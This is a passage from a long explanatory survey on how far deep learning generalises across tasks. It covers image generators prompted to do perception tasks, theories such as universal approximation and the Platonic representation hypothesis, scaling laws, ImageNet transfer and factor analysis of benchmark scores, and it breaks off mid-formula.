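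Cao and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's colours were inexact in ways the eye misses. The red, green and blue values in a grey picture they requested weren't quite equal, and a map that was supposed to show five regions, each in its own colour, seemed to have five colours but contained 22,716. A program that looks for exact colours can't read such a map, although a person can.

### Nano Banana Pro on damaged photographs

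In December 2025, *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* tested Google's image generator on a larger scale, using one fixed instruction for each of 14 tasks and no retries. The generator's pictures often looked good but were further from the originals than those from specialist models. The table gives PSNR, where higher is better, and the last column converts the PSNR gap into squared error.

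| Task | Best specialist | Nano Banana Pro | Ratio of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening low-resolution pictures | 24.58 | 20.29 | 2.7 |
| Removing light rain | 41.71 | 26.05 | 37 |
| Removing shadows | 35.37 | 20.67 | 30 |

In light rain, Nano Banana Pro scored below even two older methods that don't use deep learning, which reached 27.16 and 28.66, but it beat both in heavy rain.

One explanation for these gaps is that the scores are misleading. As with colourisation, PSNR can be lower for a believable guess, such as sharp leaves in place of a blur, than for a smear. The reference image used as the correct answer may also be flawed. In one rainy scene, Nano Banana Pro removed the mist along with the rain, which made the picture clearer but less like the reference. On NIQE, an automatic naturalness score that needs no reference image, the model had the best result for sharpening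 on all three datasets.

The other explanation is that Nano Banana Pro changes things it should leave alone. When it removed haze, it often replaced an overcast sky with a bright blue one. When it sharpened pictures, it sometimes added scenery around the edges, as if the camera had been further back. It also turned blurred Chinese characters into sharp but wrong ones. A viewer with no original to compare might believe these false details.

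Both explanations are partly right, but some results clearly favour the second. In one task, the model had to combine the sharp parts of two photographs of the same scene, each with different parts in focus. Every region was sharp in at least one photograph, so the model did not have to guess any missing detail. It still left some petals and grass blurred, and it scored far below the specialists on similarity to the source photographs.

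The claim that Nano Banana Pro's pictures look better also depends on the score used. On one set of hazy photographs, the specialist model CORUN beat it on all three automatic quality scores, none of which compares the result with an original image. The generator may still be the better choice for restoring a family photograph, but it would be a poor choice for reading a number plate.

### How Vision Banana turns answers into colours

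Prompted generators often fail to give answers in a form that a program can read. Gabeur and colleagues addressed this in April 2026 with Vision Banana, which they made by adding a small share of vision tasks to Nano Banana Pro's training data. Other models labelled the ordinary photographs in the added data, and the distances and surface directions came from computer-generated scenes.

Vision Banana gives every answer as an image that a program can decode. To label a street scene, the user lists the classes and a colour for each, such as red for cars and blue for sky. The model paints the scene in those colours, and a simple program assigns each pixel to the class with the nearest colour, so a car painted in slightly the wrong red is still labelled correctly.

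Separating objects of the same class is harder because the number of colours needed isn't known in advance. The user names the class and the background colour, Vision Banana assigns each object a different colour, and a program groups pixels of similar colour.

Distance needs a more elaborate code, since it has no upper limit and colours do. Gabeur and colleagues first squeeze the distance d, in metres, into a number between 0 and 1. With their settings, the formula simplifies to

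f = 1 − 1/(1 + d/10)²

An object 2 metres away gets an f of 0.31, one at 10 metres gets 0.75 and one at 50 metres gets 0.97. Each value of f corresponds to a colour on a cube whose three dimensions are red, green and blue. As f increases, the colour moves along the cube's edges from black to white. This path passes through far more distinct colours than a grey scale, which has only 256 levels.

To recover the distance, a program finds the nearest point on the route, reads off f and reverses the formula:

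d = 10 × ( 1/√(1 − f) − 1 )

For f = 0.75 this gives 10 × (1/0.5 − 1) = 10 metres. The code is most precise close to the camera, which suits tasks such as a robot picking up a cup. An error of 0.01 in f changes a distance of 2 metres by about 9 centimetres, but a distance of 50 metres by roughly 10 metres. In an informal test on a phone photograph of Kinkaku-ji, a temple in Kyoto, Vision Banana estimated the distance to one point as 13.71 metres, compared with 12.87 metres on Google Maps.

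### Where Vision Banana won and where it had help

Vision Banana did well against specialist models that, like it, had not trained on the benchmarks' data. On Cityscapes it beat SAM 3, the latest Segment Anything model, but fell well short of a specialist trained on that benchmark. On four depth benchmarks, its distance estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the correct value for an average of 92.9% of pixels, compared with 91.8% for the specialist Depth Anything 3. It did this without information about the camera's lens, which many specialists need.

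On nuScenes, a set of driving scenes outside those four benchmarks, Vision Banana got 64.3% of distances right by the same standard, while the specialist UniK3D got 84.0%. Vision Banana was also slightly behind several specialists on the indoor scenes of NYUv2.

Two of Vision Banana's best results involved a language model. One was on ReasonSeg, a benchmark whose questions refer to objects indirectly, so the model has to work out what to outline. Vision Banana scored 79.3 after Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each question into a plain description. SAM 3 scored 77.0 with help from the same language model, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

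The comparison on SA-Co/Gold is less fair. Most of the benchmark's questions name an object that isn't in the picture, and Vision Banana had not learned to return an empty answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite therefore checked whether the object was there, and Vision Banana outlined it only if it was. The pair scored 47.5, almost double the 24.6 of the next best system in its group.

Most of that lead came from Gemini. The overall score is roughly the product of two scores, one for judging whether an object is present and one for outlining it when it is. Vision Banana scored 56.0 on outlining, and another system, DINO-X, scored 55.2. On judging presence, Vision Banana with Gemini scored 0.84, while DINO-X without Gemini scored 0.38. If DINO-X had used the same Gemini filter, its overall score would have been about 55.2 × 0.84 = 46, nearly the same as Vision Banana's.

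All these results are zero-shot only in the narrower sense, since Vision Banana had trained on the tasks. They support joint training and are good evidence that learning from image generation transfers to vision. Vision Banana came closest to a new ability when it followed free-form descriptions in tasks where it had trained only on simpler descriptions. For example, when asked to separate the crescent-shaped croissants in a picture, it left out the other croissants. Gabeur and colleagues give only a few examples of this.

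### A video generator that answers in one step

GenCeption, a July 2026 system by Wang and colleagues, applies a similar idea to video. Generating a video by diffusion takes many steps, which is slow and unnecessary when the task has one right answer, so Wang and colleagues give the network the clean video and run it once. The network originally learned to predict the noise minus the clean video, ε − x₀. They flip the sign to get x₀ − ε, which is closer to the kind of output they want, so further training goes faster.

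They then fine-tuned the network on several tasks together, mostly with computer-generated videos of people. It matched or beat specialist models at estimating distance, surface direction and body position, among other tasks, and it also worked on real footage, animals and robots. For distance, it did about as well as leading specialist models while using 7 to 500 times less training data. That figure excludes the enormous amount of video the generator had learned from before fine-tuning.

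GenCeption performs tasks given as written instructions, but it was trained on those tasks, so its results support the same two levels of generality as Vision Banana's. Wang and colleagues also compared their generator with networks pretrained in other ways, such as by predicting hidden parts of a video. After the same fine-tuning, the generator did better.

### Prompted generators against specialists in 2026

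*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, September 2026) is the most informative test of prompting alone. It compared 20 models on 11 benchmarks, with 500 pictures from each. The image generators received only a written instruction, and the same fixed programs read every generator's answers, so no model benefited from processing designed for it.

To outline an object, a generator had to make it white and everything else black. To show distance, it had to produce a grey picture in which closer objects were brighter. To count objects, it had to put a red dot on each one, and a program counted the dots.

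The distance test was easier than the one used for Vision Banana because it didn't require distances in metres. Before scoring each picture, Di and colleagues fitted the generator's brightness values to the true distances, choosing the scale s and shift t that minimised the sum of (s × brightness + t − distance)² over all pixels. A generator could therefore do well by getting only the relative distances right.

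The first four rows of the table give the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions, where higher is better. The last two give errors, where lower is better.

| Test | Best specialist | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 | Qwen-Edit-2511 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining objects in everyday photographs | 79.4 | 70.4 | 56.3 | 30.9 |
| Outlining objects from indirect questions | 62.5 | 70.3 | 41.6 | 25.2 |
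| Outlining objects in paintings | 75.5 | 82.5 | 64.1 | 49.4 |
| Outlining objects in manga | 18.0 | 55.4 | 28.4 | 13.0 |
| Distance in indoor scenes (% error) | 4.5 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Counting (average error) | 16.7 | 7.3 | 8.6 | no valid answers |

The specialists were best on the kinds of images they had trained on, and the specialist in the first row had trained on the benchmark itself. Nano Banana 2 led on paintings, manga and questions that required reasoning. Its lead was especially large on manga, probably because the specialists had trained mostly on photographs.

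Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, two language models that answer in text, counted more accurately on average than any generator. Gemini was off by an average of 4.4 objects, but it made more very large errors than Nano Banana 2, so placing dots may be safer in a crowded scene.

The generators differed from one another as much as they differed from specialist models. Prompting worked well for one family of models and hardly at all for several others, a difference that an average over all generators would hide. ByteDance's Seedream-4.5 produced no usable outlines, and three research models designed to both understand and generate images returned their inputs with little more than a filter applied.

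In many failures, the model did not produce the expected format. On a sample of 100 photographs, GPT-Image-2 scored 24.6 when Di and colleagues asked it only to "segment" an object, and 52.5 when they added that the object should be white and the rest black. Nano Banana 2 scored about 77 with either prompt. At least for outlining objects, the best image generators have largely overcome the sensitivity to wording that Veo 3 showed, which in late 2025 seemed to be a general weakness of prompting.

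Slow speed remains a serious disadvantage of prompted models. Qwen-Edit-2511 is about 550 times slower than Depth Anything V2, processing 1.5 pictures a minute on one graphics processor compared with 828.

### What a little training adds

Di and colleagues' tests also give a baseline for Vision Banana because they include the untuned Nano Banana Pro. On RefCOCOg, where the model outlines an object from a description, Nano Banana Pro scored 67.1 and Vision Banana 73.8. The error on the KITTI driving scenes fell from 17.7% to 10.7% after tuning, even though Vision Banana had to answer in metres. The two teams used different instructions and image selections, so these gaps are approximate.

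Di and colleagues concluded that much of Vision Banana's success came from the generator it started with. This seems right for outlining objects, where Nano Banana Pro was already strong. The conclusion fits less well for estimating surface direction. None of the generators they prompted could do this reliably, but Vision Banana's average error was lower than the best specialist model's.

Gabeur and colleagues argue that their training only taught the generator how to present knowledge it already contained. The evidence doesn't show whether this is true for surface direction. The prompted generators may have encoded which way the surfaces faced but failed to use the colour code, or they may have lacked that knowledge until they learned it from the added examples.

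Judging results on this same task by eye can be misleading. In 2025 Chen and colleagues marked GPT-4o's maps of surface direction as a success. Di and colleagues examined such maps from later generators, including OpenAI's, and found that the maps looked plausible but were entirely inaccurate.

### Was the task really new?

Google and OpenAI don't publish their generators' training data, so outsiders can't check whether a task was new to a model. Di and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "zero-shot" to mean that they gave the model a written instruction and didn't change its weights. They don't claim that it was never trained on the task.

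Qwen-Edit-2511 was the best generator at estimating distance, and it beat the specialists on two of the four benchmarks, but it was among the weakest at outlining objects. Its developers had disclosed that its training included examples of distance estimation. Without that disclosure, its distance scores would have looked like strong evidence of an ability it had not been trained for. The other generators could also have been trained on the tasks they did best on.

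Tests on manga and paintings partly address the concern that a model learned the task from examples. Nano Banana 2 has surely trained on plenty of manga, but manga paired with outlines of its objects is rare, so the model probably didn't learn to outline objects in manga from examples. It may still have learned to outline objects in photographs and then applied that skill to manga. That would be a form of generality, but a weaker one than working out a new task from an instruction.

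A stricter test would use a rule the model can't have learned in training, such as a newly invented colour code. Wiedemer and colleagues came close when they gave Veo 3 a colour scale beside the picture and asked it to use those colours to show distance. Veo 3 failed, and most of the models in VIBE had similarly failed to use the colours in their example. Veo 3 is now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have repeated this test with the stronger generators of 2026. None of these studies tried lip reading.

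## Theoretical explanations of why one method fits many tasks

The experiments so far measured how far deep learning generalises, but they don't explain why one method works on data as different as colours, lips and brushstrokes. People often cite two theorems on this question, one that seems to favour general methods and one that seems to rule them out, but neither explains much. The better explanations depend on facts about real images and speech as well as about networks.

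### Universal approximation

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, studied networks with a single layer between input and output, which compute

f(x) = Σⱼ βⱼ G(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here x is the input, the β, w and b values are adjustable, and G is any function that rises from 0 to 1. Each term in the sum is one unit. The universal approximation theorem states that for any continuous function, any bounded range of inputs and any tolerance, some network of this form with enough units matches the function to within that tolerance over the whole range.

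So if some continuous rule turns brightness into believable colours, a network exists that approximates it as closely as anyone likes. The theorem doesn't give the number of units needed. It also doesn't show that gradient descent will find the weights, or that weights that fit the training photographs will work on new ones. The same paper also shows that, for any n different inputs, a network with n units can reproduce any n answers, even random numbers. A network fitted to random answers would match its training data perfectly but be useless on a new photograph.

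Hornik and colleagues concluded that the practical successes of neural networks were "not just flukes" and reflected a general ability to approximate functions. The inference is weak, because polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, yet people don't use them for tasks such as colouring photographs.

Later theorems addressed how large a network must be. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) proves that for some functions, a two-layer network needs at least 2^((k−3)/2 − 1) units to approach the accuracy of a network with 2k layers and a number of units proportional to k. For k = 43, that is more than 500,000 units. This is a good reason to use many layers for functions with the right structure, but the theorem doesn't show that colouring or lip reading has that structure. Working out how large a network must be requires assumptions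 about the task, as the forum post *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points out.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem states that no learning method can do well on every problem without strong assumptions. For example, there are eight possible pictures of three pixels if each pixel is black or white. A task assigns "yes" or "no" to each picture, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tasks. If a learner is given the answers for five pictures, eight tasks fit those answers. For each of the three remaining pictures, the answer is "yes" in four of these tasks and "no" in the other four. Any learner, including a deep network, will therefore be right about the remaining pictures half the time on average across the eight tasks.

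This calculation gives all 256 tasks equal weight, but *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real tasks are far from a uniform sample of possible tasks. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than 10 bits. Ordinary photographs can be compressed by far more, which is why image files take up less space than the raw pixels.

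Real data therefore comes from a tiny, unusually orderly part of all possible data, so a single method could suit much of it. This answers the objection but leaves open which kind of order matters and why neural networks suit it.

### Structure that images and speech share

Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, and neighbouring moments of sound usually belong to the same syllable. Convolution suits both images and speech because it processes small neighbourhoods. Images and speech also consist of small parts that combine into larger ones, which suits a stack of layers. Edges form eyes and eyes form faces, while sounds form words and words form sentences.

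If this match explains the recipe's success, removing it should raise error. In one test, LipNet's error on new speakers more than doubled when its convolutions no longer spanned several frames. But Chang and colleagues later replaced the specialised processing of mouth pixels with a plain weighted sum, and their system has the lowest published error on LRS3.

The two experiments removed different things, since Chang and colleagues kept convolutions across time. LipNet also had less than 30 hours of video, while Chang and colleagues had about 100,000 hours. The most likely explanation is that built-in structure makes up for a shortage of examples, and that a network with enough examples can learn much of that structure itself.

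The idea of parts and wholes also implies that early layers, which respond to small parts, should be more interchangeable between networks than late ones. Yosinski and colleagues found that the first two layers transferred almost perfectly between halves of ImageNet. In a 2015 experiment described in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), Lenc and Vedaldi joined the front of one vision network to the back of another through a small trained layer and found that early layers were easier to swap than late ones.

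### Many tasks as one probability problem

Colouring a photograph means estimating the probability of each colour given the brightness, and lip reading means estimating the probability of each sentence given the video. Once engineers have put a task in this form, they can use the same loss. If answer i is correct with probability pᵢ and the network outputs qᵢ, the average logarithmic loss is

−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

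which is lowest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. Language models fit the same description. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, show that a large enough model with the lowest possible loss assigns each next token a score equal to the logarithm of its true probability, plus a constant shared by all tokens.

If this explanation is right, modelling probabilities should help when an input has many acceptable outputs and make little difference when it has only one. The pix2pix experiments happened to test both cases. Adversarial terms, which reward outputs that resemble real ones, greatly improved photographs made from label maps but slightly worsened label maps made from photographs, where there is roughly one right answer.

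This explanation does not fully account for other results. Palette's architecture did slightly better than a specialist colouriser even when trained with plain squared error, which ignores the range of possible colours. Much of the progress in colourisation therefore came from something other than modelling that range. Gatys's style-transfer program had no examples of correct outputs, so it had no such probability to learn.

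The explanation is also incomplete, because the formula doesn't guarantee that a network will generalise sensibly. A photograph with a million pixels almost never recurs, so the network can't estimate the probabilities by counting how often each colour followed that exact input. It has to generalise from similar photographs.

### A preference for simple functions

A network with millions of weights could fit its training photographs with countless different functions, most of which would give nonsensical outputs on new photographs. It may generalise well because it tends to learn simple functions.

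Vallé-Pérez and colleagues tested this with Boolean functions, rules that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes or a no. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) reports that their networks, when given random weights, were biased towards simple rules. With seven inputs there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, nearly all of them patternless, so if every rule were equally likely, random weights would almost always produce a patternless one.

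These networks were untrained, so their bias toward simple functions came from the way weights determine a function, not from gradient descent. Small Boolean rules are also very different from video, so the result may not carry over. A bias toward simplicity helps only if the right answer is simple. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) argues that such a bias may improve results on structured data but will probably worsen them on more random data.

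A simple rule can also be the wrong one. Most models in VIBE seem to have learned to recognise familiar types of task instead of working out the task from the example. Both strategies fit their training data, and recognition was presumably simpler.

### The argument from free labels

A simpler explanation is that data for these tasks was easy to get. Any colour photograph can be used to train a colourisation network, with a grey copy as the input and the original as the answer. Broadcasters had already subtitled the programmes that Chung and colleagues used for lip reading. Gatys's program needed only a photograph, a painting and a network already trained by others. Later systems learned without annotators, from soundtracks or hidden parts of images. On this view, deep learning solved the tasks with ready-made answers first, and the properties of networks had little to do with the order.

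Robotics and lip reading both fit the argument. Huh and colleagues note that robots are expensive and slow, which limits the amount and variety of training data, and that the field still has no standard way to represent the state of the world. In lip reading, adding video with machine-generated transcripts to the training data sharply reduced Auto-AVSR's error.

Free data does not explain the history of object recognition. That task set off the modern wave in 2012, and people had to label more than a million photographs for it. Free data was also available long before networks could use it. Colour photographs were already plentiful in 2004, when the colourisation method of Levin and colleagues still needed users to scribble colours by hand. Lip-reading networks trained on the same YouTube clips had very different error rates, depending on their design.

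Ease of getting data therefore probably explains more about which tasks networks succeeded at soon after 2012 than about why one method could handle them all. Even its role in those early successes is uncertain. Colourisation, lip reading and style transfer are famous because networks succeeded at them, so we can't tell from these examples how often networks failed at tasks with plentiful data. A fair test would start from a list of tasks chosen without knowing the results, and compare how easy it was to get data for each with the date when a network first beat the older methods.

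### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A representation is the list of numbers that a network produces internally for an input. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and train on more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene.

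To compare a vision network with a language model, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair i, they found the k pictures that the vision network placed closest to the picture, and the k captions that the language model placed closest to the caption. The score is the average overlap:

score = average over i of | N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i) | / k

With k = 10, if three of the ten neighbours match, that pair scores 0.3. Unrelated networks would average about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

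Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text had representations more closely aligned with those of vision models, but the highest alignment score was only 0.16. They left open whether this score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or mostly disagreement. They also compared 78 vision networks and found that those that solved more of the VTAB tasks had more similar representations.

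"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and a preference for simplicity narrows the choice further. If this is right, the similarity is largely a result of broad training and scale, so it can't be the original reason that one method works on many tasks, though it could help explain transfer. The paper also notes that narrow systems might not converge, since predicting protein structures may have little in common with keeping a car in its lane.

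Their mathematical argument uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) P(b) ) ]

If cows appear in 5% of scenes, grass in 20% and both in 4%, they occur together four times as often as chance would predict, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4. In an idealised world where every picture and every caption fully identifies an event, PMI values are the same for pictures and captions. Networks trained to distinguish things that occur together from random pairs would then learn the same similarities from either. The proof doesn't cover real captions, which omit most of what a picture shows. Still, in one test on real data, colour layouts derived from how colours occur together in photographs and from how language models represent colour words both resembled Lab colour,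 a colour space based on human vision.

### Disputes over how alike networks are

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity measures rise with network size even for unrelated networks. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times and measured how high the scores went with no real match. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its score on CKA, which measures overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a measure based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

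*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between networks extends beyond near neighbours. The researchers linked all the samples by the shortest possible set of connections, and more capable networks agreed more on which samples were linked. The trend faded when they also required the distances to match. Networks are therefore converging much more on which things are related than on how closely they are related.

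In the most damaging study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbour test with up to 15 million pictures and captions. With 1,024 pairs, a car's nearest neighbours may be the only other vehicles in the set. With millions, its nearest neighbours in the vision network can be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model can be captions about the same model of car. The score for ten neighbours between vision networks and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores between pairs of vision networks and between pairs of language models remained much more stable.

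Agreement did persist when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the networks share broad categories. Missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the remaining disagreement, because agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original upward trend when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continued on two older benchmarks.

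Part of the similarity between models' representations may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Network width inflates CKA, which may account for some of the untrained score.

Balestriero and LeCun argue that the choice of training pairs matters more than scale. They prove that networks trained separately on images and text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if each learns by matching two observations of the same scene, such as two photographs or two captions. The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect training and observations that fully identify the scene. Language models instead learn from a passage and its continuation, which share an author's wording as well as a subject.

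In one set of experiments, a text network trained on matching descriptions agreed with a vision network as well after 21.6 million samples as a text network trained on next-token prediction did after 900 million. A version with 109 million weights scored 0.184 for agreement, while a language model with 72 billion weights scored 0.154. But these scores come from the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, so they are evidence only of better agreement on broad categories.

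Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether the similarity between models' internal representations has any practical effect. In a language model trained only on text, they found the internal direction that makes "elephant" more likely and "dog" less likely. They used a rotation fitted on other words to map this direction into a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added the rotated direction to that model's activations for a photograph of a dog, the model answered "elephant".

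That second model had trained on pictures with text, so they also tried 19 image classifiers that had never received any text. All 437 pairings with 23 language models worked both ways, but directions taken from the other network had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving network's own directions. About two thirds of the effect on the classifiers also extended to closely related categories, which fits the finding that networks agree mainly on broad categories.

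Evidence for some shared structure extends beyond images and captions. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) translated between the representations of different text models without any matched examples. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found that the representations of models of molecules, materials and proteins became more similar as the models improved.

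Shared broad categories would help explain why a network trained on ImageNet is so useful for recognising birds or flowers. They would help much less with estimating a camera's elevation, where ImageNet pretraining hurt performance when labels were scarce.

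## Statistical evidence on whether progress on one task predicts progress on another

Researchers have turned to records of scores to predict how fast a method will improve on a particular task, because the theories about why one method suits many tasks don't predict this. If error falls regularly as data and computing power grow, a curve measured on one task might help predict progress on another. And if the models that do best on one benchmark also do best on the rest, a gain on one could be a sign of gains on others.

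### Learning curves for images, speech and text

A scaling law is a formula that links a model's error to the amount of data or computing power that went into training it. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured such laws for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on larger and larger shares of each dataset, roughly doubling the share each time, and searched for the best network size at each step. The errors followed a power law:

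error = α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, and α and β are constants fitted separately to each task. β was −0.309 for naming the object in an ImageNet photograph. Doubling the number of photographs therefore multiplies the error by 2^−0.309, or 0.81, so an error of 40% would fall to about 32%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.309), or about 9 times as many photographs. These figures are very different for the other tasks.

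| Task | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses allowed | −0.488 | 4 times as much |
| ImageNet, one guess | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.0656 | 39,000 times |

Some of this spread comes from the choice of measure. The two ImageNet rows describe the same networks and photographs, and the last row is based on logarithmic loss, while the others are based on counts of wrong answers. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but hardly changed its slope. For instance, two quite different speech recognisers had nearly the same exponent.

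Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict images, video, pictures with captions, and maths problems, and compared them with earlier results for language. Their formula adds a floor:

loss = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

C is the amount of computing used in training, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large C became. For photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, L∞ was 2.21 and α was 0.10. With one petaflop-day of computing (a day at a million billion calculations per second), the second term, which is the part of the loss that more training can remove, is 0.143, and the total loss is 2.35. Ten times as much computing multiplies the second term by 10^−0.1, or 0.79. This reduces the second term by a fifth but the total loss by only about 1%, to 2.32.

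### What carries over from one curve to another

A forecaster can carry over the general shape of the curve, a smooth fall with diminishing returns, from one task to another. This shape appeared in every domain in both studies, although deep learning already worked on all of these tasks and data was plentiful. The curve also starts flat. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the ImageNet networks of Hestness and colleagues did little better than guessing, and someone who saw only that part of the curve could easily have dismissed the method.

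The rate of improvement on one task doesn't give the rate on another. In the results of Henighan and colleagues, α was 0.048 for language, 0.14 for video and 0.17 for maths. It even differed between copies of the same photographs at different resolutions, at 0.19 for 8 by 8 pixels and 0.10 for 32 by 32. The starting level also varies, as it did among the lip-reading networks trained on the same YouTube clips.

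We also can't tell from a model's loss when it becomes useful, such as whether a loss of 2.32 means that a picture would fool a human judge. When Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators to classify ImageNet photographs, larger generators kept classifying better even after their loss on image generation had almost stopped falling, so models can improve on one task while barely improving on another.

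The best network size grew with computing power at a fairly similar rate in every domain, following a power law with an exponent between 0.64 and 0.75. This helps an engineer plan a training run in a new domain, but it doesn't help predict how good the result will be.

### ImageNet gains on practical datasets

For years, researchers treated a higher ImageNet score as progress in computer vision generally. To test this, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 pretrained networks on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The networks ranged from AlexNet to designs from 2022, and their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%. The study tested whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also perform better on other datasets, while most transfer experiments test whether pretraining helps at all.

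The slopes below are for networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet. A slope of 0.29 means that a score ten points higher on ImageNet was associated with a score 2.9 points higher on the practical task.

| Dataset | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
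| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The satellite result means little, because every network above 60% on ImageNet already scored over 98.5% and had almost no room to improve. Scores on the eye disease task had more room. Fang and colleagues raised theirs by at least 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with clinicians, by using larger images, more varied training images and extra data. With these changes, a ResNet-50 scored 0.896, and the deeper ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, scored 0.890. The winner of the public competition on this dataset reached 0.936, so higher scores were possible, but switching to the better ImageNet architecture did not produce them.

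Similarity to ImageNet was a poor predictor of which tasks would benefit. The cassava leaf task uses ordinary photographs but benefited almost not at all, while the task using microscope images of proteins benefited the most. I would be cautious about the protein result, because a correlation of 0.26 leaves over 90% of the variation between networks unexplained.

In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did consistently better on 12 other datasets, but all 12 consisted of pictures from the web, as ImageNet does. Fang and colleagues found that, for five of the six practical datasets, a network's average score on the other practical datasets helped predict its accuracy even after they accounted for its ImageNet score. So progress on the practical tasks was partly shared, and ImageNet accuracy captured only some of that shared progress.

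### A common factor in benchmark scores

Benchmarks for language models look more closely connected. Researchers measure the connection with factor analysis, which Charles Spearman developed in 1904 for human test scores. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, it separates the variation that tests share from the variation peculiar to each. With one factor, and scores rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the model is

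score of model i on benchmark j = λⱼgᵢ + uᵢⱼ

where gᵢ is the model's level on the common factor, λⱼ is the benchmark's loading and uᵢⱼ is everything else. If a maths test has a loading of 0.9 and a coding test 0.8, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor explains 0.9² = 81% of the variation in maths scores and 64% in coding scores.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 language models on 10 widely used benchmarks, and every benchmark's loading on that factor was above 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another collection of scores, though up to three factors were stronger than random data would produce. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the second comes from principal components, which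 mix the noise of individual benchmarks with what the benchmarks share, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) points out.

Scores on different tasks can share a large common factor without a general ability behind them. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both rise with age. Similarly, a large new language model has usually been trained with more computing power and more text of every kind than a small old one, so it does better at both law and chemistry, even if nothing it learned about one helped with the other. Suppose each model's score on a task is the sum of a size effect with variance 3, shared by both tasks, and a task-specific skill with variance 1, where the two skills are independent of size and of each other. The two scores then correlate at 3/4 across all models and at zero among models of the same size.

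*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) tested part of this explanation by removing the differences that model size could predict. The first eigenvalue, which measures how much variation the largest factor explains, fell from 11.70 to 9.34, so size accounts for some of the common factor but far from all of it. Much of the remainder could still come from shared training, because the number of weights is only a rough proxy for the quantity and quality of training data.

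The reason scores rise together matters to forecasters when training changes. If developers keep adding data of every kind, scores will probably keep rising together whether or not a general ability exists. If they concentrate on one task, scores can diverge, as they did for Qwen-Edit-2511, which was strong at estimating distance but weak at outlining objects.

### Epoch's capability index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have taken all the tests, so the method uses models that have taken several to work out how hard each test is relative to the others. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

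expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

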